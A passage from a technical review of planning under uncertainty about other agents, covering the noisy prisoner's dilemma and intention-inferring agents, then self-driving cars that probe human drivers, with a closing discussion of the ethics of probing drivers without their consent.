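If the second player in the locked-door example from the previous section either always holds the door shut or never does, planning with noise overestimates the chance of getting through, so the example becomes a counterexample. The proof wrongly assumes that replacing the updated belief about the other player with the original one can only lower the value. The switch may still work well in the tiger game, where noise tends to make the planner underestimate how well it can do.

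Sonu tested the hybrid on a version of the game in which, after someone opens a door, the tiger stays where it was three times out of four, so earlier growls still help to locate it. Each run lasted 30 steps. When set to stay in its noise phase longest before switching, the hybrid took about half the computing time of a planner that modelled the second player throughout, but it earned significantly less. Switching earlier raised both its earnings and its computing time, bringing them closer to the other planner's.

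## The prisoner's dilemma when moves can go wrong

In the tiger game, a planner could treat the second player as noise or as someone with a hidden belief. In the noisy prisoner's dilemma, it needs to model both noise and a hidden intention. Accidents reverse some moves, and no evidence helps predict the next accident, so this uncertainty is aleatory. The other player's intention is also hidden, but that player's moves provide evidence about it, so this uncertainty is epistemic. When a planner sees a hostile move, it has to judge how likely it is that the move was an accident rather than intended.

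### One accident between two copycats

In each round, two players choose at the same time to cooperate or defect. If both cooperate, each earns 3 points, and if both defect, each earns 1. If only one defects, the defector earns 5 and the other earns 0. A player always earns more in a single round by defecting, but players who meet repeatedly can do better by cooperating. In the noisy version, each intended move has a probability ε of turning into its opposite. The resulting moves determine the points, and both players see them, but neither sees what the other intended.

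Tit-for-tat, the best-known strategy for the repeated game, cooperates first and then copies the other player's last move. Without errors, two tit-for-tat players earn 3 points each in every round. If one defects by accident, the other defects in the next round, while the first goes back to cooperating because the other had just cooperated. They then take turns defecting until another accident either restores cooperation or leaves them both defecting.

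Over a long game, two tit-for-tat players spend a quarter of their rounds in each of the four possible outcomes, so each averages (3 + 5 + 0 + 1)/4 = 2.25 points. Two players tossing fair coins would do equally well, a comparison also made in *Automata representation of successful strategies for social dilemmas*. The average is the same for any ε above zero, because a lower error rate only lengthens each phase. This is why Molander (1985), in *The Optimal Level of Generosity in a Selfish, Uncertain Environment*, found that tit-for-tat deteriorates drastically at arbitrarily low noise.

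### Fixed rules of forgiveness

Molander's remedy was to cooperate some of the time regardless of what the other player did. Generous tit-for-tat does this by cooperating with a fixed probability after the other player defects. If ε is 0.10 and that probability is one-third, two such players average 2.74 points, close to the 2.89 they would earn if both always tried to cooperate. Molander also showed that a player can be generous without inviting exploitation. With the same numbers, an opponent of generous tit-for-tat earns 2.54 by always trying to defect and 2.72 by always trying to cooperate.

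Contrite tit-for-tat corrects a player's own mistakes. A player who defects by accident keeps cooperating when the other player retaliates, because the retaliation was justified, and both players then go back to cooperating. A third strategy, win-stay, lose-shift, repeats its last move after earning 3 or 5 and switches after earning 0 or 1. Wu and Axelrod (1995), in *How to Cope with Noise in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma*, compared all three. Generosity worked very well against players that had not adapted to noise, and contrition worked even better against players that had. Win-stay, lose-shift was not robust. Against a constant defector, for example, it switches every round and so cooperates half the time.

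Generous tit-for-tat forgives defections at the same rate whatever the opponent has done before, so it forgives the tenth in a row as readily as the first. Au and Nau (2006), in *Is it Accidental or Intentional?*, wanted a program that would use the opponent's history, and took inspiration from a British officer's story of trench warfare. During a lull, a salvo landed near the British, and a German soldier climbed onto his parapet to apologise and blame the Prussian artillery. Au and Nau thought the apology was convincing because it fitted the German infantry's earlier behaviour.

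Their program looks for rules that the other player has followed without exception. If a move breaks one of these rules, the program waits a few rounds. It treats the move as an accident if the old behaviour returns, and as a change of strategy if it doesn't. In a 2005 competition with 10% noise, the program came third out of 165, behind two entries that had teams of other programs feeding them points.

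Au and Nau's program has also done well in much larger tests. Harper, Knight and colleagues (2017), in *Reinforcement learning produces dominant strategies for the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma*, ran a tournament of 176 strategies 50,000 times with 5% noise. The program won at least three-quarters of the time, but it didn't win at 1% noise. The generous and contrite versions of tit-for-tat missed the top 15 at 5% noise. Glynatsi, Knight and Harper (2024), in *Properties of winning Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma strategies*, drew random groups from 195 strategies, and the program had the best median rank in tournaments with up to 10% noise.

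### How much forgiveness the evidence supports

Under Bayes' rule, how readily a player forgives a defection depends on the history. Suppose a player is 95% sure that the other means to cooperate, the error rate ε is 0.10, and the other defects. The probability that the other meant to cooperate but defected by mistake is 0.95 × 0.10 = 0.095. The probability that it meant to defect and did so is 0.05 × 0.90 = 0.045. Given the defection, the probability that it meant to cooperate is therefore 0.095/(0.095 + 0.045), or about 68%.

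Each defection divides the odds of goodwill by nine, and each cooperation multiplies them by nine. If the other player's intention stays the same, a second defection in a row lowers the probability of goodwill to 19%, and a third lowers it to 2.5%. If the other player cooperates after the first defection, the probability returns to 95%. The player should therefore treat one defection as an accident, but not two in a row. If the player starts less than 90% (1 − ε) sure of the other's goodwill, even the first defection is more likely to be deliberate than accidental.

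A planner that treated all of this as noise would expect a defection with probability 14% in every round, regardless of earlier moves. The player distinguishes accidents from intentions, so it raises that forecast to 36% after the first defection. Tit-for-tat makes the opposite mistake to the noise planner by responding to every accident as if it were deliberate.

Van Lange, Ouwerkerk and Tazelaar, in *How to Overcome the Detrimental Effects of Noise in Social Interaction*, found that accidents also made people cooperate less when their partner followed strict tit-for-tat. This drop could come from the accidents themselves or from doubt about what the other player intended. To separate the two causes, Rand, Fudenberg and Dreber (2015), in *It's the thought that counts*, had people play with an error rate of one in eight and showed some of them what their partner had intended.

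| Benefit of cooperating, relative to its cost | Errors, intentions hidden | Errors, intentions shown | No errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 times | 32% | 60% | 49% |
| 4 times | 59% | 75% | 78% |

The percentages show how often people cooperated. When people could see their partners' intentions, accidents were just as common, but cooperation was about as high as in games without errors. Most of the lost cooperation therefore came from not knowing what the partner intended. When a partner's intention and move differed, people's next choice matched the intention 82% of the time. But Rand and colleagues estimate that about 15% of players in the low-benefit games punished defections they knew were accidental.

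Players usually can't see each other's intentions, so Arechar, Dreber and colleagues (2017), in *I'm just a soul whose intentions are good*, let people announce their intended moves. Most of the messages were honest, but they increased cooperation only when the benefits of cooperating were high, and reduced it when those benefits were low. A general warning about accidents can also help. In *Playing repeated games with large language models*, GPT-4, an older language model, began to cooperate again after a defection when researchers told it that other players sometimes make mistakes.

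### An agent that infers intentions

*Intention Inference Under Execution Noise* (Mahadew and Shock, 2026) compared an agent that infers intentions with one that can't. The first agent solves a POMDP whose hidden state is the pair of moves the players intended. It observes the resulting moves and knows ε, the probability that a player's move differs from the one intended. Both moves come out as intended with probability (1 − ε)², only a given player's move goes wrong with probability ε(1 − ε), and both go wrong with probability ε².

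The agent learns how the other player chooses its next intention by counting how often each pair of intentions follows another, starting every count at one so that no transition has probability zero. The outcome agent learns and plans in the same way, but the states of its MDP are the visible moves, so it cannot represent the possibility that the other player meant to cooperate and defected by mistake.

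Both agents use active inference, a framework from theoretical neuroscience in which an agent chooses plans that minimise a quantity called expected free energy. This is equivalent to maximising

E[ln P̃(o)] + information about the state + information about the transition model

The first term is the agent's expected preference for what it will observe. P̃ is higher for outcomes that earn more points. The second term measures how much the agent expects a plan to reveal about the current state, which for the intention agent means the players' intentions. The third measures how much it expects the plan to reveal about how the other player responds. The last two terms give the agent a reason to probe, much like the exploration bonuses described earlier.

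Each agent played against tit-for-tat, win-stay-lose-shift, and a copy of itself. Games lasted 5,000 rounds, with error rates (ε) from 0 to 0.25, and Mahadew and Shock averaged the results over 30 random seeds. In self-play, the intention agents cooperated more than the outcome agents at ε = 0.05, and the two were about level at 0.10. Between 0.10 and 0.15, cooperation between intention agents collapsed to 25% of rounds and their scores fell below those of the outcome agents, which declined gradually.

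The shorter games that Mahadew and Shock used to tune the agents show the same reversal in self-play. The table gives average points per round at the settings they selected.

| ε | Self-play, intention agent | Self-play, outcome agent | Against tit-for-tat, intention agent | Against tit-for-tat, outcome agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 2.80 | 2.66 | 2.78 | 2.77 |
| 0.10 | 2.76 | 2.61 | 2.57 | 2.57 |
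| 0.15 | 2.36 | 2.51 | 2.37 | 2.37 |
| 0.20 | 1.89 | 2.28 | 2.28 | 2.25 |
| 0.25 | 1.93 | 1.93 | 2.22 | 2.26 |

### How much the comparison shows

Mahadew and Shock report that the intention agent had a consistent advantage against tit-for-tat at every noise level. The tuning games hardly support this, since the two agents' scores never differ by more than 0.04 in the table and neither is always ahead. Those games had 1,000 rounds and only five repetitions, so a small advantage might appear in the longer games. There was little room for a large one, though, because at ε = 0.10 both agents already earned 2.57 against tit-for-tat, and a player that always tries to cooperate earns 2.64.

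The agents may have been so close because tit-for-tat's intentions are not really hidden. Tit-for-tat intends to copy the agent's last visible move, so an agent that can see that move already knows what tit-for-tat intends to do next. The outcome agent's states contain that move. The intention agent predicts from the move it meant to make, which is a worse guide whenever its own move has gone wrong. Tit-for-tat is therefore a poor test of whether inferring intentions helps.

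Win-stay, lose-shift also responds only to visible moves, and both agents learned to exploit it. If an agent keeps defecting, this opponent alternates between cooperating and defecting, so the agent earns 5 and 1 in turn. The average is 3, the same as for mutual cooperation without errors. The outcome agent scored slightly higher against this opponent because the intention agent was more willing to cooperate and so took longer to start exploiting it.

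Mahadew and Shock also removed both information terms. Neither agent then exceeded 20% mutual cooperation against tit-for-tat, whereas the full intention agent reached 70% at ε = 0.10. The intention agent also did slightly worse than the outcome agent without these terms. This is probably for the same reason that the passive learner stayed away from the unknown partner. An agent that doesn't yet know how its opponent responds expects to gain by defecting, and while it defects it learns little about what steady cooperation would bring. In the full version, the information terms favoured cooperation from about round 15 to round 25, and by the time they had faded, the intention agent had learned that cooperation was worthwhile.

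A larger problem with the comparison is that only the intention agent knew ε. Mahadew and Shock acknowledge this but argue that the number would be useless to an agent whose model has no hidden intentions to apply it to. However, they also mention that an outcome agent whose starting beliefs reflect the noise recovers much of the advantage, which weakens their argument. They leave a proper comparison with such an agent to future work.

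The intention agent's advantage largely disappeared in the stag hunt, and so did the sudden collapse in self-play. In that game, mutual cooperation pays each player more than defecting against a cooperator, so players have no reason to exploit a partner who cooperates.

### Why cooperation collapses

One might expect cooperation to collapse when noise makes accidents and hostility look alike. Mahadew and Shock argue that this isn't what happened. They derive a limit on how many defections an agent can forgive in a window of h rounds, by comparing a player that means to cooperate throughout with one that means to defect throughout. Let p be the learned probability that the other player, after a round in which both meant to cooperate, will mean to cooperate again. Goodwill then lasts for all h rounds with probability pʰ, and the largest forgivable number of defections is

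k* = ½ [h + ln(pʰ/(1 − pʰ)) / ln((1 − ε)/ε)], rounded down

The first term sets the limit at half the rounds. The second term raises that limit if lasting goodwill is likely and lowers it if not. This second term has more effect when noise makes each move less informative.

In self-play, the intention agents planned five rounds ahead. By round 500, p averaged 0.954 at ε = 0.05, 0.907 at 0.10 and 0.761 at 0.15. The limit was two defections in all three cases. Even at ε = 0.15, a player that always intends to cooperate stays within that limit 97% of the time, while one that always intends to defect stays within it only 3% of the time.

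The chance that goodwill lasts for five rounds changes much more, falling from 0.79 to 0.61 and then to 0.255 (0.761 to the fifth power). So at ε = 0.15 the agent expects at least one deliberate defection in most five-round windows. On this account, it retaliates because it expects real hostility, even though it can still recognise accidents. The cooperation rates were 80%, 60% and 25%, each within about one percentage point of these probabilities.

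Mahadew and Shock point out that three matching points are weak evidence. The tuning games give a stronger reason to doubt that cooperation depends on pʰ. If it did, cooperation should fall as agents plan further ahead, unless p rose just enough to compensate. At ε = 0.10, with the same learning speed, agents that planned three, five and ten rounds ahead all cooperated in 74% of rounds. The value of p also comes from the same games whose collapse it is supposed to explain, so its fall may partly result from the collapse.

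The claim that accidents remain distinguishable from hostility also depends on comparing a player that always means to cooperate with one that always means to defect. If p is 0.761 and each round is independent, a player means to defect in all five rounds less than 0.1% of the time, but in one or two of them about 65% of the time. A player that means to defect once stays within the limit of two visible defections 91% of the time, almost as often as one that always means to cooperate. Agents can thus easily tell accidents from constant hostility, but not from an occasional deliberate defection.

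Mahadew and Shock report in an appendix that such mixed behaviour lowers the limit by at most one defection. But by their formulas, the limit falls from two to zero at ε = 0.15.

The speed of learning seems to matter more than the planning horizon. At ε = 0.05, intention agents cooperated 82% of the time when they revised their model of the other player every 50 rounds, but 16% when they revised it every five. Frequent revision makes each agent respond to short runs of bad luck, and its response changes what the other agent sees.

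Cooperation also depends on the agents' starting beliefs. With initial counts that favoured reciprocity, the agents cooperated in 71% of rounds at ε = 0.15, close to the 72% that accidents would allow two players that always meant to cooperate. With initial counts that favoured defection, the rate was 14%. So two agents that infer each other's intentions can still cooperate at this noise level if they start out expecting reciprocity.

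### Learning about an opponent who is learning too

In self-play, accidents can lead to deliberate defection. After a few unlucky moves, one agent decides that the other has turned against it and defects on purpose. The second agent correctly recognises this and retaliates. Both agents add these deliberate defections to their counts, so they expect more of them. Tit-for-tat also retaliates, but its rule stays the same, so an agent's model of it can keep improving.

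Mahadew and Shock attribute the collapse to accurate inference, because by then the hostility is real. Each agent does read the other's current intention accurately, but it also assumes that the other follows a fixed rule, which is false when both are learning. Mahadew and Shock list this assumption among the study's limitations and suggest that agents could forget old evidence or watch for changes in behaviour.

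*Evolving general cooperation with a Bayesian theory of mind* (Kleiman-Weiner, Vientós and colleagues, 2025) describes an earlier agent that avoids much of the problem by trying to infer the other player's type, which stays fixed. The type could be selfish, altruistic or the same as the agent's own, for example. The agent starts with a 50% belief that the other player is the same type as itself, and it values their payoff in proportion to that belief.

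The agent judges a refusal to cooperate by considering what the other player probably believed at the time. If that player had just been refused cooperation, its own refusal may be fair reciprocation, so it is weaker evidence of selfishness. Reasoning about the other player's beliefs could require endlessly nested beliefs, as in the tiger game. Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues avoid the nesting by using one shared belief, the one an outsider would form after seeing everything that both players saw.

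In the evolutionary simulations, the cooperative fixed rules broke down when errors exceeded 10%, while this agent still outcompeted its rivals at two to three times that rate. The agent forgives more readily as it becomes more certain of the other player's type, so an error late in a friendly game does less damage than one at the start. The simulations measured which strategies spread through a population, so their error rates aren't directly comparable with the collapse in self-play. The agent's list of possible types also included every type it met, an advantage that real planners may lack.

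The shared belief works only if the players have seen the same things. In one version, where each pair met only once and everyone watched, cooperation survived even when more than 20% of moves were accidental, but selfish players took over once observers misperceived 7.5% of moves.

A planner can also model the other player's learning directly. *Peer-Aware Cost Estimation in Nonlinear General-Sum Dynamic Games for Mutual Learning* (Soltanian and Zhang, 2026) does this for games in which two agents act continuously while each infers the other's goals. Its method did better than methods that ignored the other agent's learning. But the planner still has to judge whether the other player is learning, and a wrong guess can lower its reward, as it did for one learner in the tiger game.

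## A self-driving car and a human driver

A player in the noisy prisoner's dilemma risks a few points while it works out what the other player intends. A self-driving car has a similar problem with the driver in the next lane, but a wrong guess can cause a crash. Engineers have traditionally avoided the problem by making the car treat other vehicles as moving obstacles. The car predicts where each one will go and stays out of its way. *Planning for cars that coordinate with people* (Sadigh, Landolfi and colleagues, 2018) describes the resulting driving as physically safe but defensive and opaque.

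### One lane change

Suppose a self-driving car is coming up behind a slow lorry and needs to move left. A human driver in the left lane is almost alongside and may either slow down, which would open a space in front of them, or hold their speed. A planner that has to choose one path now, and makes no allowance for information it might get later, can only use space that will be free in both cases, which is usually the space behind the driver.

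Some made-up numbers show what the planner loses. Merging behind the driver takes an extra 4 seconds. Merging ahead takes no extra time if the driver makes room, but otherwise both cars have to brake hard, which the planner counts as a loss of 20 seconds. The car can also nudge towards the lane line first, which takes 1 second and shows whether the driver will make room.

If the driver is equally likely to make room or not, the car loses an average of 10 seconds by merging ahead and 4 by merging behind. A planner with a frozen belief does not nudge, because it predicts the same choice with the same odds a second later. A planner that accounts for learning can plan to nudge, then merge ahead if the driver slows and behind if not, which loses 1 + 0.5 × 4 = 3 seconds on average.

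| Chance that the driver makes room | Planner with a frozen belief | Planner that expects to learn |
|---|---|---|
| Below 25% | Merges behind | Merges behind |
| 25% to 80% | Merges behind | Nudges, then decides |
| 80% to 94% | Merges ahead at once | Nudges, then decides |
| Above 94% | Merges ahead at once | Merges ahead at once |

The frozen belief makes the car too cautious in the second row and too bold in the third. At 90%, for example, merging ahead at once carries an average penalty of 2 seconds and leads to hard braking one time in ten. Nudging first reduces the penalty to 1.4 seconds and avoids the hard braking. Certainty equivalence makes the car even bolder, since the car then merges ahead whenever the chance is above 50%.

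Treating the driver's choice as fresh randomness every second also distorts the forecast, as it did with the solvent. Suppose a driver who makes room falls back by 2 metres a second for five seconds, a driver who doesn't stays level, and the two are equally likely. The chance of gaining at least 4 metres of room is then 50%, and so is the chance of gaining at least 8. A planner that treated each second as a separate coin toss would put these chances at 81% and 19%, overestimating the first and underestimating the second.

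Updating the car's belief about the driver between plans may not help, because both kinds of driver can behave the same way when the car stays in its lane. If they do, the car keeps to its lane and never learns which kind of driver it faces, like the passive learner in the partner example.

A self-driving car can benefit from planning around other drivers' responses even when it learns nothing about them. *Planning for Autonomous Cars that Leverage Effects on Human Actions*, a poster by Sadigh, Sastry, Seshia and Dragan, shows a car that merges behind a human driver when it treats them as a moving obstacle, and ahead of them when it anticipates that they will brake. That car has a single model of how the driver will respond, but a car that is unsure which model is right also has to decide whether to find out.

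### A reward for information

The most direct way to make a car probe is to reward it for what it learns. Sadigh, Sastry and colleagues (2016), in *Information Gathering Actions over Human Internal State*, did this for a car that does not know whether a driver is attentive or distracted. At each step, its reward is

H(b) − H(b′) + λ × (reward for driving well)

Here b is the belief before the driver responds and b′ is the belief afterwards. H is entropy, a measure of how uncertain a belief is. With two possibilities, entropy is 1 bit when each has a probability of 50%, 0.47 bits when one has a probability of 90%, and zero when one is certain. The second part of the reward covers ordinary driving, including avoiding collisions. Sadigh and colleagues chose its weight λ by experiment.

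To evaluate a manoeuvre, the car predicts how an attentive driver and a distracted driver would each respond. It assumes that drivers know what it is about to do and choose the response that is best by their own reward function. To allow for imperfect drivers, it treats worse responses as exponentially less likely, which lets it use Bayes' rule to calculate how each response would change its belief. The information reward is large if an attentive driver would brake and a distracted one would carry on, and zero if both would respond in the same way. The car takes the first action of the best plan, observes the result and plans again, which is called model predictive control.

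Sadigh and colleagues learned the drivers' reward functions from demonstrations in a driving simulator. They used inverse reinforcement learning, a method for inferring people's goals from their actions. To model a distracted driver, they reduced the weight that the general driver model gave to avoiding collisions.

Sadigh and colleagues tried the planner in three scenes. The car nudged into the human driver's lane on a highway, braked when the driver was behind it, and inched forward at an intersection. They had not programmed any of these manoeuvres, which came from maximising the reward.

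Sadigh and colleagues then tested the planner on eight people aged 21 to 26, who drove in a simulator with a steering wheel and pedals. Each person drove against the probing car and against a car that only updated its belief from what it happened to see, once with each while paying attention to the road and once with each while playing a game on a phone. The researchers recorded the probability the car assigned to the driver being attentive throughout each drive.

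Across both cars, this probability averaged 0.66 for attentive drivers and 0.34 for distracted ones. The probing car's estimates were more accurate for both groups of drivers. When the probing car nudged in or braked, attentive drivers kept a larger distance and distracted drivers reacted less. The two groups drove much more alike around the passive car.

Eight people is a small sample. The test statistics are also very large for a study of this size (F = 3,080 in one comparison), probably because the analysis counted many moments from the same drive as separate data points. The direction of the result is still plausible, since it held in all three scenes and matched the simulations.

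A better estimate of the human driver is useful only if it improves the car's driving. In 2016, Sadigh and colleagues didn't claim that it did, but *Planning for cars that coordinate with people*, which extends their work, reports that active information gathering also improved efficiency.

An information reward encourages a car to gather information even when that information is of no use to it. A car with no reason to leave its lane can still earn the reward by testing the driver next to it. Ghose, Gitelson and colleagues (2026), in *Robots Influencing Humans to Reveal their Goals during Collaboration and Competition*, report a similar problem in a kitchen, where a robot must work out which dish a person is making. A robot that maximised information took many wrong actions, because the recipes shared their early steps. For example, reaching for a mixing bowl reveals little if both pancakes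 and muffins need one. Their own robot weighs information against progress on the task, and steers people towards moments when different goals would require different next steps.

*Generalized Information Gathering Under Dynamics Uncertainty* (Palafox, Li and colleagues, 2026) derives a more general information reward that works with many kinds of model and belief update, and proves that the usual measure, mutual information, is a special case. It does not specify how many seconds a bit of information is worth to a car.

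### A tree of possible responses

The planner in Hu and Fisac's *Active Uncertainty Reduction for Human-Robot Interaction* (2022) approximates the belief-space equation directly, without a separate reward for information. Information therefore adds to a plan's value only by making better driving possible. This approach is called implicit dual control, whereas explicit dual control adds a reward for information.

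Both depend on the dual effect introduced earlier, which Hu and Fisac define for hidden categories as well as hidden numbers. An action has this effect on a category if it can change the entropy of the planner's belief about that category. In their main example, the hidden numbers are the proportions in which the human driver's actions combine what a focused driver and a distracted driver would do, and the hidden category is the lane the driver prefers, left or right.

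Exact belief-space planning is impractical here, so Hu and Fisac use a scenario tree, which samples only a few of the driver's possible responses:

1. The tree starts from the current positions of the cars and the current belief. For a possible first action, the planner samples a few combinations of driver type, lane preference and random disturbance.
2. Each sample leads to a new point in the tree with its own positions. The planner uses Bayes' rule to work out what it would believe there.
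3. The tree branches again from each of these points for a small number of steps, two in their illustration. After that, each branch continues for a few more steps without splitting or learning.
4. A solver adjusts all the actions in the tree together to minimise the average cost, with each branch weighted by its probability. The car takes the first action and builds a new tree 0.2 seconds later.

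The positions, beliefs and probabilities in the tree all depend on the actions the car considers. If moving closer to the driver early separates the branches, later actions can fit each kind of driver better, which lowers the average cost. The solver can therefore find a useful nudge without any instruction to look for one. The tree only approximates belief-space planning, because it uses few samples and replaces the distribution of the driver's actions with a bell curve to make the belief easy to update.

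### Expecting evidence or just receiving it

Hu and Fisac compared their planner with four others on simulated roads. All five had the same driving objective and used the same method to infer the human driver's hidden state from observations. They differed in whether they took into account what they could learn about the driver later when choosing an action.

| Planner | How it plans | Solving time, one human | Solving time, three humans |
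|---|---|---|---|
| Implicit dual control | Scenario tree in which beliefs update along each branch | 0.478 s | 4.03 s |
| Explicit dual control | Adds a reward for information | 0.481 s | 4.17 s |
| Non-dual scenario tree | Scenario tree in which observations never update the belief | 0.184 s | 1.37 s |
| Certainty equivalence | Acts as if its best estimate were right | 0.333 s | 0.775 s |
| Strategy alignment | Infers which strategy the humans are following and adopts the matching one | 1.92 s | 19.3 s |

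The non-dual tree gives the cleanest comparison because it is so similar to Hu and Fisac's planner. They even used its solutions as the starting point for their own solver, but the cars controlled by the two planners still drove very differently.

The researchers tested each planner with several designs, varying settings such as the acceleration limit and the weight on avoiding collisions, and ran 100 trials per design. The implicit planner offered a better trade-off between safety and performance than the three planners that did not probe. It collided in fewer than 15% of trials even with its least conservative design. That rate would be far too high on a real road, so it is useful only for comparing planners in the same trials. The explicit planner also had few collisions, but its driving costs were consistently higher.

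In one trial, the implicit planner overtook the human driver in 6 seconds. The strategy-alignment planner was still behind when the simulation ended at 10 seconds, because it had not discovered that the driver was willing to make room. The certainty-equivalent planner drove unsafely in the same trial.

In another trial, the driver's preference changed from the right lane to the left after 6 seconds. The implicit planner had approached along the centre of the road, where it could learn more about the driver's preference and avoid a collision more easily. When the preference changed, the planner turned sharply right and got past. All three non-probing planners crashed, although they kept updating their beliefs and replanning. So a car that doesn't probe may go too slowly, but it may also go ahead on a guess that a probing car would have checked, as in the third row of the lane-change table.

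The implicit planner was too slow to run in real time. Each planning step covered 0.2 seconds, but solving it took more than 0.4 seconds with one human and about 4 seconds with three. Hu and Fisac ran the planner in MATLAB on a desktop computer, so better software would help, but the number of branches grows exponentially with the number of people.

A later comparison gives some independent support for leaving out the information reward. Wang, Chakravarty and Lyu (2026), in *When to Probe and When to Act*, rebuilt several planners for their own simulated lane merges. Hu and Fisac's planner succeeded in 91.4% of runs. A planner with an information reward gained more information (0.188 nats against 0.122) but succeeded in only 86.6%, and one that limited risk without probing succeeded in 85.6%. Wang and colleagues had to change the model of human responses in Hu and Fisac's code, so they did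 not test exactly the original method.

### A shared opening move

A contingency game needs fewer branches because the plan forks only when the planner expects to know what the other person intends. Peters, Bajcsy and colleagues proposed the method in 2024. *Cascaded consensus splitting for multi-branch contingency games* (Lechardoy, de las Heras Molins and colleagues, 2026) explains and extends it.

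The planner lists the possible intentions of the people around it. For each one, it computes a trajectory for the car and the trajectories the others would choose in response. The car's trajectories must begin with the same actions because the true intention is not yet clear. They can separate at the branching time, when it is expected to be clear. The planner looks for the set of trajectories with the lowest average cost, weighted by the probability it currently assigns to each intention.

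To estimate the branching time, the planner assumes each intention in turn is the true one and simulates how its belief would change. It calculates when the remaining uncertainty would fall below a set threshold in each case, and uses the latest of these times. If the branching time were at the end of the plan, the car would need a single path that suited every intention, as it does with a frozen belief.

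Contingency games lie between passive learning and belief-space planning. The planner accounts for future evidence and avoids committing to one course of action until that evidence arrives. However, it treats the branching time as fixed while it chooses its actions, so it ignores the benefit of actions that would make the evidence arrive sooner.

Keeping options open can be valuable even without probing. Suppose the driver in the lane-change example will reveal their intention after one second anyway, and the car can hold its position beside them until then, losing that second. Waiting and then choosing delays the car by 3 seconds on average, just as nudging did. A planner with a frozen belief would start dropping back at once, and by the time the driver made room, the gap ahead might be out of reach. Early moves on the road often rule out later ones in this way. Passive learning did not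 have this disadvantage in the version of the partner example where the type became public, because staying out for one round left all the later choices open.

A single branching time works poorly with several people because their intentions become clear at different times. A plan that branches only after every intention is clear doesn't use what the car has already inferred about the nearest person, while a plan that branches earlier commits the car before the others' intentions are clear. Lechardoy and colleagues give each person a separate branching time, so the plan splits each time another person's intention becomes clear.

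They tested this on a simulated robot that had to pass two people on a road, one after the other, with the second starting to move later. In 100 pairs of runs, separate branching times raised the success rate from 66% to 94%. The older method succeeded in four runs where the new one failed. In some failures, the robot had not prepared for the second person and stopped out of excessive caution. In others, the solver didn't finish its calculation properly and the robot broke its safety limits.

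The new method was also faster, at 0.46 seconds per step instead of 1.72, because it solved the combinations of intentions in parallel. In a larger test, the car had to overtake slow traffic among four drivers, each with two possible intentions, which makes 16 combinations. With the new method, the car finished safely, while the version with a single branching time did not complete the manoeuvre. But a typical planning step took 2.14 seconds, so the method is not yet fast enough for a car in heavy traffic.

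### When to stop probing

Once a car knows enough about a driver, further probing only takes time and adds risk. With exact belief-space planning, the car stops probing on its own because more information no longer improves its decisions. A planner with an information reward needs some other way to stop probing.

Wang and colleagues define clarity as β = 1/(1 + variance), where the variance describes the car's uncertainty about the driver. Clarity is near 0 when that uncertainty is very large and 1 when there is none. The planner pays a penalty of λ(1 − β), averaged over its planning horizon. Each equal addition of evidence raises clarity by less than the one before, so the incentive to probe shrinks gradually, with no fixed cut-off. For example, raising precision (one divided by the variance) from 1 to 2 increases clarity from 0.50 to 0.67, but raising it from 4 to 5 increases clarity only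 from 0.80 to 0.83.

This also limits how much the planner will give up for information. Compared with a planner that has no information term, the extra cost of its plan is at most

λ(1 − β) + solver error

The variance can't rise along a plan in the model, so the average penalty is never more than λ(1 − β), and the planner will give up at most that much to remove it. When the clarity β is 0.9, that is a tenth of λ. This limit applies to the planner's own estimate of its costs and doesn't directly limit the danger to the other driver. The designer sets how strict it is by choosing λ.

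A separate safety rule sets a minimum for the average safety margin in the worst 5% of predicted outcomes, a measure called conditional value at risk. The planner requires a larger margin when its predictions about the driver are less certain, so the car then has to probe from further away. The planner can break this rule, but it incurs a penalty when it does.

In 500 simulated merges, this planner succeeded 94.6% of the time and crashed six times (1.2%). The two closest rivals, one of them Hu and Fisac's, crashed seven and eight times (1.4% and 1.6%), so the difference could easily be chance. A second experiment, with 2,880 runs across merges and intersections, is more informative. In it, Wang and colleagues removed parts of their planner to see what each contributed.

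| Version of the planner | Success | Crashes | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Certainty equivalence | 78.4% | 5.6% | 5.01 s |
| Fixed safety margins, no probing | 86.7% | 0.5% | 7.92 s |
| Probing without adaptive margins | 88.2% | 2.1% | 6.21 s |
| Probing with adaptive margins | 92.9% | 0.9% | 5.63 s |

The car with fixed margins was the safest and the slowest. The car that probed with adaptive margins saved more than two seconds but crashed slightly more often. Without those margins, the probing car crashed about four times as often as the fixed-margin car, so the benefit of probing depends heavily on the margins that constrain it.

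*Multimodal Belief-Space Covariance Steering with Active Probing and Influence for Interactive Driving* (Chakravarty, Dolan and Lyu, 2026) also limits probes according to their worst predicted outcomes. Its car succeeded in 96% of simulated merges and took about 2.0 seconds, while a risk-aware planner that did not probe succeeded in 87% and took 4.7 seconds. Part of the gain came from driving closer to other vehicles, at an average gap of 7.6 metres instead of 9.8. An older probing planner without such a limit did worse than the planner that did not probe, succeeding in 82% of merges and taking 6.8 seconds.

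The new planner failed mainly in dense, fast traffic. The car had little room for a useful probe, so it sometimes misjudged an aggressive driver and committed to an unsafe path. Chakravarty and colleagues want to try planning probes several steps ahead.

### Learning about a driver or persuading one

In the lane-change example, the driver has already decided whether to make room, and the nudge only reveals the decision. A real nudge can also change the decision. In Chakravarty and colleagues' intersection scene, two cars arrive at the same time and neither has priority. The self-driving car makes small movements forward, and the other driver takes them as a commitment to go first and yields.

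He, Dong and Li (2025), in *Planning Persuasive Trajectories Based on a Leader-Follower Game Model*, design a car to do this on purpose. They model each driver as a leader, who expects to go first, or a follower, who expects to yield. The human watches the car, judges which role it has taken, and tends to adopt the opposite one. The car's planner takes into account that driving like a leader in the first part of the plan makes the human more likely to follow in the second. The plan has four branches, one for each combination of the human's roles in the two parts. The predicted chance of keeping a safe distance must stay above a set level.

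This changes what the car can learn from a probe. A driver who brakes may be considerate, or may have braked only because the car crossed the line. A planner that assumes each driver has a fixed type will classify both as considerate, and may later expect them to yield without being forced. Sadigh and colleagues mention the opposite possibility, that probing makes a defensive driver more aggressive. The learning agents in the prisoner's dilemma had a similar problem, since each assumed that the other followed a fixed rule.

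### Probing people who did not agree to it

When a self-driving car brakes to test the driver behind, that driver has not agreed to the test. The test is most dangerous if the driver is looking at a phone, which is one of the things it is meant to detect. In the user study, the car braked less when the driver was distracted, but it had to start braking before it could detect the distraction. The other driver also shares the risk, while most of the benefit goes to the people in the self-driving car. Hu and Fisac's planner accounts only for the car's own performance, though they suggest that it could take other people's interests into account.

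Human drivers probe each other all the time, for example by inching forward at a four-way stop. That is a fair defence of a self-driving car using manoeuvres that other drivers expect and can easily refuse, but a poor defence of it braking in front of someone to check whether they are paying attention. Sadigh and colleagues did not test whether people would accept being probed, and warn that people might not react well.

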